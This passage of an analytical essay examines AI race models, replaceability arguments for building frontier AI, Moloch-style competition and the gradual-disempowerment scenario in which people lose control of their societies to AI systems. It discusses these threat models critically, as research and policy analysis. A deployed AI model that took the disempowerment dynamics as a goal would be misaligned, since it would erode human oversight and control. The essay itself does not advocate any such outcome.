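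More safety research may not be enough if the companies keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that beats the best human experts in every field. If the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan took from a scenario and did not estimate. Making every laboratory raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power reduces the chance to about 54 percent. A limit on every laboratory's capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to about 4 percent.

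A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm's believable commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down, and they put more weight on this than Gan does. Neither model supports the common claim that rivals will speed up to offset a careful company's slowdown. Gan warns, however, that rivals' response depends on how the prize is set up, and that they could speed up instead.

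In Gan's model, a change of rules could also slow the race, which a change of attitude cannot do. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord might make development safer at a given pace but leaves each company with as much to gain from hurrying as before.

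### Four kinds of race between two states

The thresholds that Roussel and colleagues give for two evenly matched states come from a more general model with four parameters. Besides the cost of losing control of superintelligence, these are the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage and technological uncertainty. Several of the team work at KU Leuven, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Four regimes can result:

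- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the states are in an assurance game.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses and the state behind it races.

The winner's advantage, W, enters the arithmetic in the same way as enmity, since losing a safe race is worth 1 − W. If the loser of a safe race still got 30 percent of what the winner got, the threshold for pausing would fall from about 1.6 to about 0.8 against a paused rival, and from about 8.9 to about 5.9 against a racing one. Governments could lower W by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. They raise it, at least in each other's eyes, when they talk as though second place were worthless. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, made this point about US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that if China led, "nothing else would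 matter".

The effect of the capability gap is harder to guess. The formulas in the preprint give the following ranges for the ratio of harm to benefit when the winner takes everything and small leads count for a lot:

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **73%** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
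| **88%** | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If both governments put the ratio at 4, a large lead is good for safety. Evenly matched states would have to trust each other to pause, while a state with an 88 percent chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would then pause too. If both put the ratio at 2, the same lead rules out a joint pause. The state behind has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause but a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses, which is enough to make racing worthwhile.

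The United States can try to widen its lead without China's consent, for example by restricting chip exports. Amodei proposed combining such restrictions with a slowdown, and Sinha objected that this describes Subversion. In Sinha's reading of the model, Subversion ends when the state behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, however few chips it has. The formulas support this reading, but they also show that a larger lead reduces the risk within Subversion. When the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, the follower's racing carries about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lead grew until the follower would win fewer than one in a hundred races in which both paused, the follower would still race, but the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.4 percent. Export controls might therefore make the race less dangerous even if they fail to persuade China to pause.

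Other models give less reason to favour large leads. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work, a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that widens its lead through measures its rival sees as hostile may also increase enmity.

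The remaining parameter in Roussel and colleagues' model, technological uncertainty, measures how much a given lead counts. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. Doubling the parameter lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, which makes pausing easier. But no government can keep a technology mysterious for long, and uncertainty tends to shrink as research goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project.

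### What "the equilibrium is to race" proves

A proof that racing is an equilibrium holds for the payoffs, options and beliefs it assumes. It does not show that these are fixed, and modelers mostly do not claim that it does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), for example, presented the journal version of *Racing to the precipice* as a guide to making AI development safer, if its results hold up in more realistic models.

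Some conclusions of race models follow from what the models assume the actors can do. For example, two models of states racing towards advanced AI differ on whether one state can reduce the danger by being careful when its rival is not. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, both countries face the full danger if either one hurries, even if the careful country wins. Being careful against a hurried rival therefore lowers a country's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so both countries racing is always an equilibrium. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful state that wins against a reckless one still prevents the catastrophe, so a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause even if its rival does not.

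"Pause" also means different things in different models. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides that hold off build nothing, so the threshold at which holding off becomes stable does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. In the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause still compete, but with complete safety, and one eventually wins, so losing matters a great deal. A government official who cites either result should first check which kind of pause is being proposed.

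Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strongly they must want to be first for that to be an equilibrium. Citing the strength of this desire as evidence that the laboratories have to race would be circular, because Gan derived it from the assumption that they race at this speed. If they are hurrying partly out of habit or excitement, in the model all of their speed will still result from competition.

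Actors can also add options that a model leaves out. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some cases both states do better by keeping the pact, so nobody has to enforce it. A state choosing only between "race" and "pause" could not make this bargain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared, accumulating risks to a racing game could create conditions for cooperation.

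A defender of the structural view can fairly reply that actors also need a reason to change the game. A common speed limit, a merger or a treaty requires several actors to act together, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with rivals that did not pay. The parts of the model that the actors control collectively may therefore stay as they are for the same reasons that the race began. But the reply applies less to parts that one actor can change alone. The leader in the Armstrong model gains by promising to share its prize, even if nobody else promises anything, and a company can publish its rate of progress without permission.

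Timing also limits these choices. If the decisive period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's racing case, a binding promise or a disclosure rule could take effect within it, but two governments that only then began to overcome decades of mistrust would probably be too late.

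## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

If several rivals will build the same system within months, a company that slows down seems to change only who builds it. People who make this argument can accept that the company is free to slow down and able to bear the cost, but they deny that doing so would be effective. Their argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do what an actor declines to do, equally soon and in the same way.

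Amodei made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Amodei added that even a halt agreed by every democracy would not stop authoritarian countries. In June, around the time of its *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a pause. According to Quartz (2026), the company held that one laboratory stopping alone would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that was needed. Legislators have argued similarly. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen."

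Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If we do not build it, others will.
2. They will build it about as soon.
3. It will be no safer in their hands, and may be less safe.
4. Our abstaining would have no other good effect.

The conclusion is that we may build it, or even that we ought to.

The first premise shows only that abstaining would not keep the technology from ever being built, so a company could accept it and still hope to delay the technology. If the second premise is also true, abstaining would cause no useful delay, but it might still affect how well the technology is built. The third premise rules that out, and the fourth rules out any other effect, so abstaining achieves nothing. Even then, "we may build it" follows only if nothing makes an act wrong except a worse outcome, an assumption that people who use the argument rarely state. "We ought to build it"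 also requires that others would build it worse, that our building it would stop them or improve what they do, and that we have a duty to bring about the best outcome we can.

### George and the zealous rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the unspoken moral premise in 1973. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who would pursue the work with much greater zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, seems bound to tell George to take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes, separates Williams's two objections to this reasoning: that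 utilitarians hold George responsible for what the rival would do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, saw no good reason to call an act wrong if it really makes no difference to the outcome. Someone who refuses anyway, on the principle that evil may enter the world but not through them, avoids taking part in it, but other people will probably suffer as a result.

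Yet Glover also thought that a scientist who takes such a job has usually not shown that doing so makes no difference. "Someone else will do it" covers only one effect of the decision. The scientist could have done useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might not have bothered to do. Colleagues who respect the scientist may come to think better of weapons work. Years in a job one despises can also damage a person's honesty and self-respect. Glover accepted that these side effects might not outweigh the reasons for taking the job if the scientist were a little-known chemist with a large family and no other offer.

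MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defined the difference a worker makes as the value of what the worker does minus the value of what the replacement would have done. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, in a post where the next candidate would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. The same calculation can favour taking a job with a petrochemical company. An engineer who causes no more emissions than the next candidate would, and gives away much of the salary, leaves nobody worse off and some people better off. MacAskill did not extend this defence to hired killers or concentration camp guards.

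George keeps the zealot out by taking the laboratory's only post, but a company that joins the AI frontier keeps nobody out. Kuhn similarly argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so when someone turns down a job, nobody else gets it. An engineer who joins such a firm adds to its workforce, just as a new AI company adds to the number of racers. MacAskill's subtraction therefore makes little or no difference in either case.

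### How much time a pause buys

Amodei's phrase was "nearly as fast", and the difference between "nearly as fast" and "as fast" is the time that restraint can buy.

Suppose the leading company would reach some capability on 1 January and its nearest rival on 1 April, and that the rival's speed does not depend on what the leader does. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it reaches the capability in mid-February, so the world gets it six weeks later and the leader is still ahead. If the leader pauses for five months, it reaches the capability on 1 June, two months after the rival, and the world gets it only three months later than it would have without the pause. In general, a pause delays the capability's first arrival by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Pausing for longer than the lead puts the company further behind its rival without adding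 to the delay.

Anthropic's view that a lone pause would mainly change who leads is right only for pauses longer than the lead. Amodei's own figures support this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei judged Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The true delay is somewhat shorter because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) noted.

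Rivals may also respond to a pause. With the same three-month lead, and six weeks counted as a month and a half, the results are:

| How rivals respond | Six-week pause | Five-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| **They carry on as before** | Frontier six weeks later, leader six weeks ahead | Frontier three months later, leader two months behind |
| **They pause for just as long** | Frontier six weeks later, leader three months ahead | Frontier five months later, leader three months ahead |
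| **They pause for half as long** | Frontier six weeks later, leader about nine weeks ahead | Frontier five months later, leader two weeks ahead |
| **They speed up and gain two months** | Frontier one month later, leader two weeks behind | Frontier one month later, leader four months behind |

A pause can work even if rivals copy only part of it. In the five-month case, if rivals wait two months, the leader draws level with them and the frontier is delayed by the full five months. For a hostile response to make the capability arrive sooner than it would have without a pause, rivals would have to gain more than three months, the leader's entire lead. A smaller gain can still do harm by bringing the companies level, because close races are the most dangerous in the Armstrong model.

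We have some reason to expect rivals to slow down a little, even if they don't mean to. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, and followers can train their systems on the outputs of the leader's, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A leader that stops releasing new models gives its followers less to copy. The models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also predict that rivals will slow down partway. These predictions have hardly been tested for pauses of the length that would matter most. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Amodei's hope that slowing down would give "an extra year or two". If rivals carry on as before, no company with a lead of a few months can gain that much time alone. All the American companies together could gain six to 12 months at most, because they would then be limited by their lead over Chinese developers.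 This helps explain why Amodei also wants to restrict chip exports, which might lengthen that lead.

The claim that six weeks is too short to matter is different from the claim that someone else would do it, and Glover answered it with an example. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Troubled by conscience, they come back a week later and each take a single bean from every bowl. This time no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor has done a fraction of it. By the same reasoning, a company that brings dangerous capabilities forward by a week has done a fraction of the harm of bringing them forward by a year. Glover was inclined to make an exception for contributions that never add up to anything noticeable. A company could claim this exception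 only if everybody's haste together made no noticeable difference to safety, and few people who worry about the race believe that.

### Whether a careful builder makes AI safer

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if an existing company is first to reach some dangerous capability, and 10 percent if a careful newcomer is. If the newcomer has one chance in four of being first, its arrival lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17.5 percent. But if the added competition makes every company hurry, and this raises each one's risk by three percentage points, the overall risk is 20.5 percent, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. If instead the newcomer's example leads its rivals to take more care, and their risk falls from 20 to 15 percent, the overall risk drops to about 14 percent.

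These figures are invented, but they show how much the total depends on the rivals. Even a newcomer with a perfectly safe system would lower it only to 15 percent if it had no effect on anyone else. The calculation also assumes that only who finishes first matters. If a careless company can still cause the disaster after a careful one has succeeded, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, building carefully does not protect anyone from the other companies.

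Whether joining the race makes rivals hurry is therefore central. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, even as its example of good practice (its "race to the top") encourages them to follow suit. Zvi thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because even Anthropic's best practice is nowhere near good enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that no state is certain to race whatever happens, and that a state that races persuades its opponents that they need to. This counts against the first premise as well as the third, but less so among American companies, several of which are plainly building frontier systems already.

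The newcomer also has to stay careful. MacAskill discusses the danger that people who enter a lucrative trade for good reasons come to share their colleagues' values, and suggests declaring one's intentions so publicly that it would be embarrassing to abandon them. Anthropic did declare its intentions, but *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that its leaders broke or quietly walked back important safety commitments. If that is right, the gap between 10 and 20 percent in the example is too large.

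MacAskill's best-known example of doing good inside a bad enterprise is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. George could imitate him by working slowly. But an AI company that did so would fall behind and lose whatever influence it hoped to gain, so it has to be good at the work it considers dangerous.

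### What a refusal can change

If George takes the job, the disappointed applicants will probably complain about the shortage of posts. If he turns it down on principle, other chemists may think a little worse of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought such effects were usually small but could build on themselves. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, and so gains more votes, while people holding a currency lose confidence in it when others sell. Glover called these spirals and admitted that nobody can say in advance where one will start. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

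A refusal works as a signal only if people notice it and can tell why it happened. A company that never enters the race sends no signal, because nobody can tell whether it had scruples or lacked money. A leading company that stops when it could continue gives much clearer evidence that it takes the danger seriously. Prominence also matters for individuals. Glover noted that a refusal by Bertrand Russell would have made news, unlike one by most scientists.

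Amodei has described such signals in recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, who quotes the story, worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The story is also one executive's account of his competitors' motives. But if it is accurate, it is evidence against the fourth premise, because the companies responded to people who had refused to work for them.

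### Excuses, justifications and shared responsibility

Justifying an act means showing that it was not wrong, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong but denying that the person deserves full blame. George might justify taking the job by arguing that it may lead to fewer weapons than if his zealous rival took it. He might excuse taking it by citing his children and his lack of other work.

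An AI company that says it had no choice may be conflating two defences. The first is that a pause would have bankrupted it, which might excuse going ahead. The second is that a pause would have changed nothing, which is supposed to justify going ahead. A rich company with close rivals has at most the second defence, and a struggling company with a long lead has at most the first. That someone else would do the work is a weak excuse on its own because, as Glover observed, somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer.

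People do consider how replaceable someone was when they assign blame. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) set out a model in which an observer imagines replacing a person with someone else and asks how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. The model predicts that people hold a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. It describes how people judge and doesn't show that they judge well. If six companies could each easily stand in for the others, an observer who reasoned this way would hold each of them only slightly responsible for something they all did.

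An obvious reply is to ask what would happen if every company reasoned this way. Glover was wary of this reply. A state that disarms because the world would be better if every state did may be the only one to disarm, and may not survive. But the reply does show that if each company builds only because the others will, the premise that someone else would build it anyway is true only because the others have accepted the same argument. The companies could change that only by acting together.

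The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for situations of this kind, most fully in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot afford the deposit on another within reach of her job. Her landlord, her employer and the planners who shaped the city may all have obeyed the law and treated her decently, yet she faces homelessness. Young called this structural injustice, in which social processes expose some people to domination or deprivation while benefiting others, even though most of those involved follow accepted rules.

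People usually assign responsibility by looking for the person whose faulty act caused the harm. Young called this the liability model and reserved it for crimes and negligence. For structural injustice she proposed a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares responsibility for it. That responsibility is mostly a duty to join with others in changing the process, and involves much less blame for the past. How much a person should do depends on their power over the process, what they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

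A company or worker who could be replaced still has this kind of duty, because it never depended on whether their contribution made the difference. A laboratory that could not slow frontier development alone would still have to work for a limit that also bound its rivals. Its duty would be greater than a junior engineer's, since it has more power and receives more of the profit. Young was writing about injustice, so her account would fit badly if the danger threatened everyone equally. It fits the AI race better to the extent that a few companies collect the gains while people with no say in the matter carry the risk. In a foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young was too lenient, arguing that someone who keeps neglecting a duty to help change things eventually deserves blame.

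### Influence from the frontier

A defender of building can accept most of this and still argue that common limits need advocates whom governments and rivals will listen to, and that companies with frontier models get that hearing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. When Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. A company that had stayed out of the race could not have made that promise or had a rival match it. Safety researchers also need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not apply to stronger ones.

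This is a much better argument than "someone else would build it anyway", because its defender claims to be hard to replace. It also needs more evidence, since other groups supported those laws and nobody knows whether they would have passed without Anthropic. The Effective Altruism Forum critic accuses the company of also lobbying against strong regulation, and a place at the frontier would have given that lobbying more weight too.

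Even if the reply succeeds, it supports staying close to the frontier, not pushing it forward. Zvi notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second or joint first place. By the earlier arithmetic, a company with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and still be first, or for four months and be only one month behind. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that a lead over autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. A company could use its lead over rivals in the same way, but the lead improves safety only if the company gives some of it up.

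## Whether race models leave too much out

Someone who interprets everything AI companies do as racing can explain away even a decision that seems to be a step back from the race, such as giving up part of a lead for the sake of safety. If waiting wins the company trust among regulators and recruits, they can call it a clever way to compete, and if the company loses its lead by waiting, they can say the decision made no difference because a rival took its place.

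A totalising model treats every possible act as either a move in the race or irrelevant, so nothing could count as leaving the race. Readers can test for this by asking someone who uses the model what a company, government or worker would have to do to leave, and checking whether anything would qualify.

A totalising model can explain both a company that waits for its testers and one that doesn't, so neither could be evidence against it. A model can be crude or pessimistic without having this fault. A game in which companies can only hurry or take care leaves out mergers, but a modeller can add them and work out the result. A forecast that no company will ever wait three months for its testers is pessimistic, but a single company that waited that long would refute it.

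Restraint can be a way to compete, and a company may delay a release mainly to impress regulators. But that is a claim about one company's motive, and evidence could count against it. For example, the company may have kept the delay secret from regulators.

### Competition as Moloch

The best-known candidate for a totalising model of competition is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg made him an image of modern civilisation in the poem *Howl*. Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody controls and that leaves everyone worse off. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen examples in the essay.

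In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats land on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to spend all their time looking for food, and fewer of them starve. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. The remaining rats have no advantage over each other, because they have all made the same sacrifice. Alexander thinks that companies that underpay their workers and countries that build up their armies can be in the same position.

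Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people value. Resources are sometimes plentiful. Employers can push workers only so far, because exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. And people coordinate through governments, professional codes and social pressure. Alexander fears that technology will weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but it no longer has to when a machine can pick coffee more cheaply.

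By the test above, the essay is close to totalising about any single country or company. On Alexander's account, a country that bans dangerous technology within its borders can lose to less careful outsiders, copy them, or spend more and more on keeping them out, and none of these lets it escape. The world as a whole can escape by putting one authority in charge of everything. Alexander wants to "install a Gardener over the entire universe", meaning a superintelligence that shares human values. He is therefore calling for coordination, and people who cite the essay as proof that nothing can be done have overlooked its conclusion.

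Alexander concludes that only something above the competition can help, because nobody inside it can resist it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this remedy accepts a substantial risk of tyranny, a danger Alexander also acknowledges. The case for taking that risk is much weaker if smaller groups can escape competition by themselves.

Scientific journals, one of Alexander's own examples of competitors trapped in a race, have partly changed course. He wrote that no journal has a reason to be the only one to require studies to be registered in advance and to publish negative results, because its findings would be duller than its rivals'. But the journal *Cortex* had begun in 2013 to accept some studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results, and more than 300 journals have since offered to do the same. The first journals to change did not need a world authority, and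 their rivals did not drive them out, though most research is still published in the old way.

*Perfect Competition*, a sequel to Zvi's post, accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what the competitors are competing for. Since much else of value remains, it concludes that real competition is imperfect. Alexander could answer that good things survive because of his four brakes, and that the brakes are wearing out. But he would then have to say roughly how fast, or the survival of good things could never count against his argument, and it would become totalising after all. Carlsmith also leaves open how much different kinds of goodness handicap a competitor. A safety test that takes a day sets a company back much less than one that takes a year.

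Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95 percent selfish. Whether it would win depends on the numbers. Alexander's examples include fish farms that pollute the lake they share. Suppose there are 1,000 farms, and that a filter costs its owner $300 and saves every farm $1. The total saving is $1,000, but a selfish owner counts only their own $1. An owner who counted the other farms' savings at 5 percent of their value would think the filter worth about $51, which is still less than it costs. They would have to count those savings at about 30 percent for the filter to seem worth buying.

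A model that shows why nobody will act alone can help people coordinate. A rule that made every farm install a filter would work even if all the owners were selfish, since each would pay 300 and gain 1,000. Owners who understood this would campaign for the rule instead of appealing to one another's consciences.

The name "Moloch" may also hide things that people could change. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse ...*, criticised an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark used Moloch to explain the AI race. Carrigan objected that Tegmark had used folklore to explain competition between capitalist firms when he could have used political economy or even conventional economics. A word that covers rats, armies and AI companies draws attention to what they have in common and away from who owns the companies and what their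 investors expect, both of which laws can influence. But replacing "Moloch" with "capitalism" would not help if the speaker thought that capitalism left no way out either.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

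If AI did the work of employees, officials and soldiers, people would lose much of both kinds of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing them.

One sentence in their summary seems to allow no exceptions: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." On this view, a company that kept people in charge would hardly matter, because less scrupulous rivals would replace it. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would become more dependent on the government, which would need them less.

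But Kulveit and colleagues do name possible remedies, including limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic processes and international coordination. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They still believe that "it is currently possible to intervene".

The word "currently" matters because, on their account, some forms of resistance work only for a limited time. A general strike is powerful as long as employers need workers. In an automated economy, people could still strike, and could perhaps afford to, but the owners could ignore them.

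### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička thinks both show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any meaningful opposition.

Jedlička criticises the two scenarios for including only feedback that reinforces itself. For example, job losses might weaken trade unions, which would make further job losses easier. But job losses might also provoke strikes that slow automation, which would partly correct the process. Both scenarios also treat society as a set of interacting systems, an approach that sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict between groups. As a result, Jedlička argues, technology becomes the main source of agency and people become onlookers. Jedlička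 prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Jedlička then describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, since people respond to AI as they understand it. For example, workers may turn against AI if they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

People who share an interpretation can also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects supporters of AI to mobilise too, and imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with people who have lost their jobs to AI.

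Past decisions and existing institutions also matter. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute about how far apart the rails of a railway track should be, and such choices become hard to reverse once people have built around them. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether developers let anyone download their models, to have similarly lasting effects. Different regimes will also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb job losses better than the United States. A uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore unlikely.

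The remaining mechanisms are psychological. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children became strongly attached within days to robots that could not speak. People who grow attached to AI systems may come to defend them. Others may show reactance, the urge to win back a freedom they feel they are losing. A strong enough reaction to AI could redirect the technology before it reached the point people feared. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

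The criticism that opposition is missing is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution and explain why each might weaken. They claim that opposition would probably fail, which could be true even if there were a lot of it. Jedlička gets closer to the real disagreement by doubting their assumption that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt.

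Much then depends on the order and pace of automation. If AI replaces office workers before it can replace police and soldiers, angry citizens may confront a government that still needs their cooperation. If AI replaces the security forces first, or if people lose their jobs too gradually to provoke a revolt, citizens may never get that chance. Neither paper estimates which is more likely.

Jedlička also accepts that past revolts often had little lasting direct effect. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made breaking textile machines a capital crime, and the machines remained in use. Jedlička accepts, too, that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Several of the mechanisms could even speed it up, because attachment creates supporters for AI and past investment makes it harder to turn back. Jedlička concludes only that the future has more branches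 than the gradual scenarios allow, though a society might follow one of those scenarios for years before unrest interrupted it.

### What carries over to race models

Jedlička criticizes gradual-disempowerment scenarios, and even suggests that a scenario built around an AI arms race between the United States and China may be closer to reality. Some of Jedlička's objections hardly apply to race models, which are about conflict and have companies and governments making the choices. Several race models also contain feedback that slows the race. For example, in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one company slows down, its rivals partly follow.

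The conflict in a race model is nearly always between developers, and the customers, voters and employees who might object to the race seldom appear. Modellers usually fix the payoffs in advance, although how bad it is to come second depends partly on what people think second place means. Models with identical players leave out the differences between regimes. Attachment and reactance would affect the race less directly, by changing how many people support or oppose the developers.

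A modeller can add the public without much trouble. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, hurrying gained a company 1 if its rival took care and 2 if its rival also hurried. Suppose that boycotts, lawsuits and resignations now cost any company that hurries an amount k:

| Cost of public opposition | If the rival takes care | If the rival hurries | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k below 1** | Hurrying is better | Hurrying is better | Prisoner's dilemma |
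| **k between 1 and 2** | Taking care is better | Hurrying is better | Assurance game |
| **k above 2** | Taking care is better | Taking care is better | No reason to race |

When k is 0.8, the opposition is real and expensive but changes nothing, as pessimists expect. If supporters of AI reward companies for hurrying, they reduce k, so a campaign that would otherwise have ended the race might only turn it into an assurance game.

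The effect of public opposition also depends on which companies it hurts. Suppose the public punishes the whole industry whenever any company hurries. A company whose rival is already hurrying then loses k whether or not it hurries too, so it still gains 2 by hurrying, however large k is. Opponents who want to stop a race would do better to distinguish between careful and careless companies.

The original game was simplified in that its payoffs left out any such reaction, but it did not imply that one was impossible. The same is true of most formal race models. In the Armstrong model, every safety level is a move in the race, so even a team that takes every precaution is still competing. The model would be totalising only if someone insisted that everything a real company does must correspond to some safety level. A promise to share the prize does not correspond to one, yet adding such a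 promise to the model makes the race safer.

Gan's model comes closer to having this fault. Gan assumes how fast the laboratories move and derives from that how much they want to win. A slower pace would therefore imply only a weaker desire to win, never that something other than competition had set the pace.

### Determinism with an "unless"

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for determinism in one prominent text from each of three camps that disagree about almost everything else. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, celebrates technology and free markets. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm AI does to marginalised communities.

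For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future it described, which groups and values it favoured, what role it gave to science and technology, and whether it treated AI's course as inevitable or left room for human agency.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found a form of determinism in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. For MIRI, disaster is almost certain unless governments quickly create a global "off switch" for superintelligence. For Andreessen, markets and technology lead to abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that technology has a fixed course, and defends the right not to build harmful systems. But Oldenburg and Papyshev think DAIR replaces technological determinism with a social kind, in which AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist.

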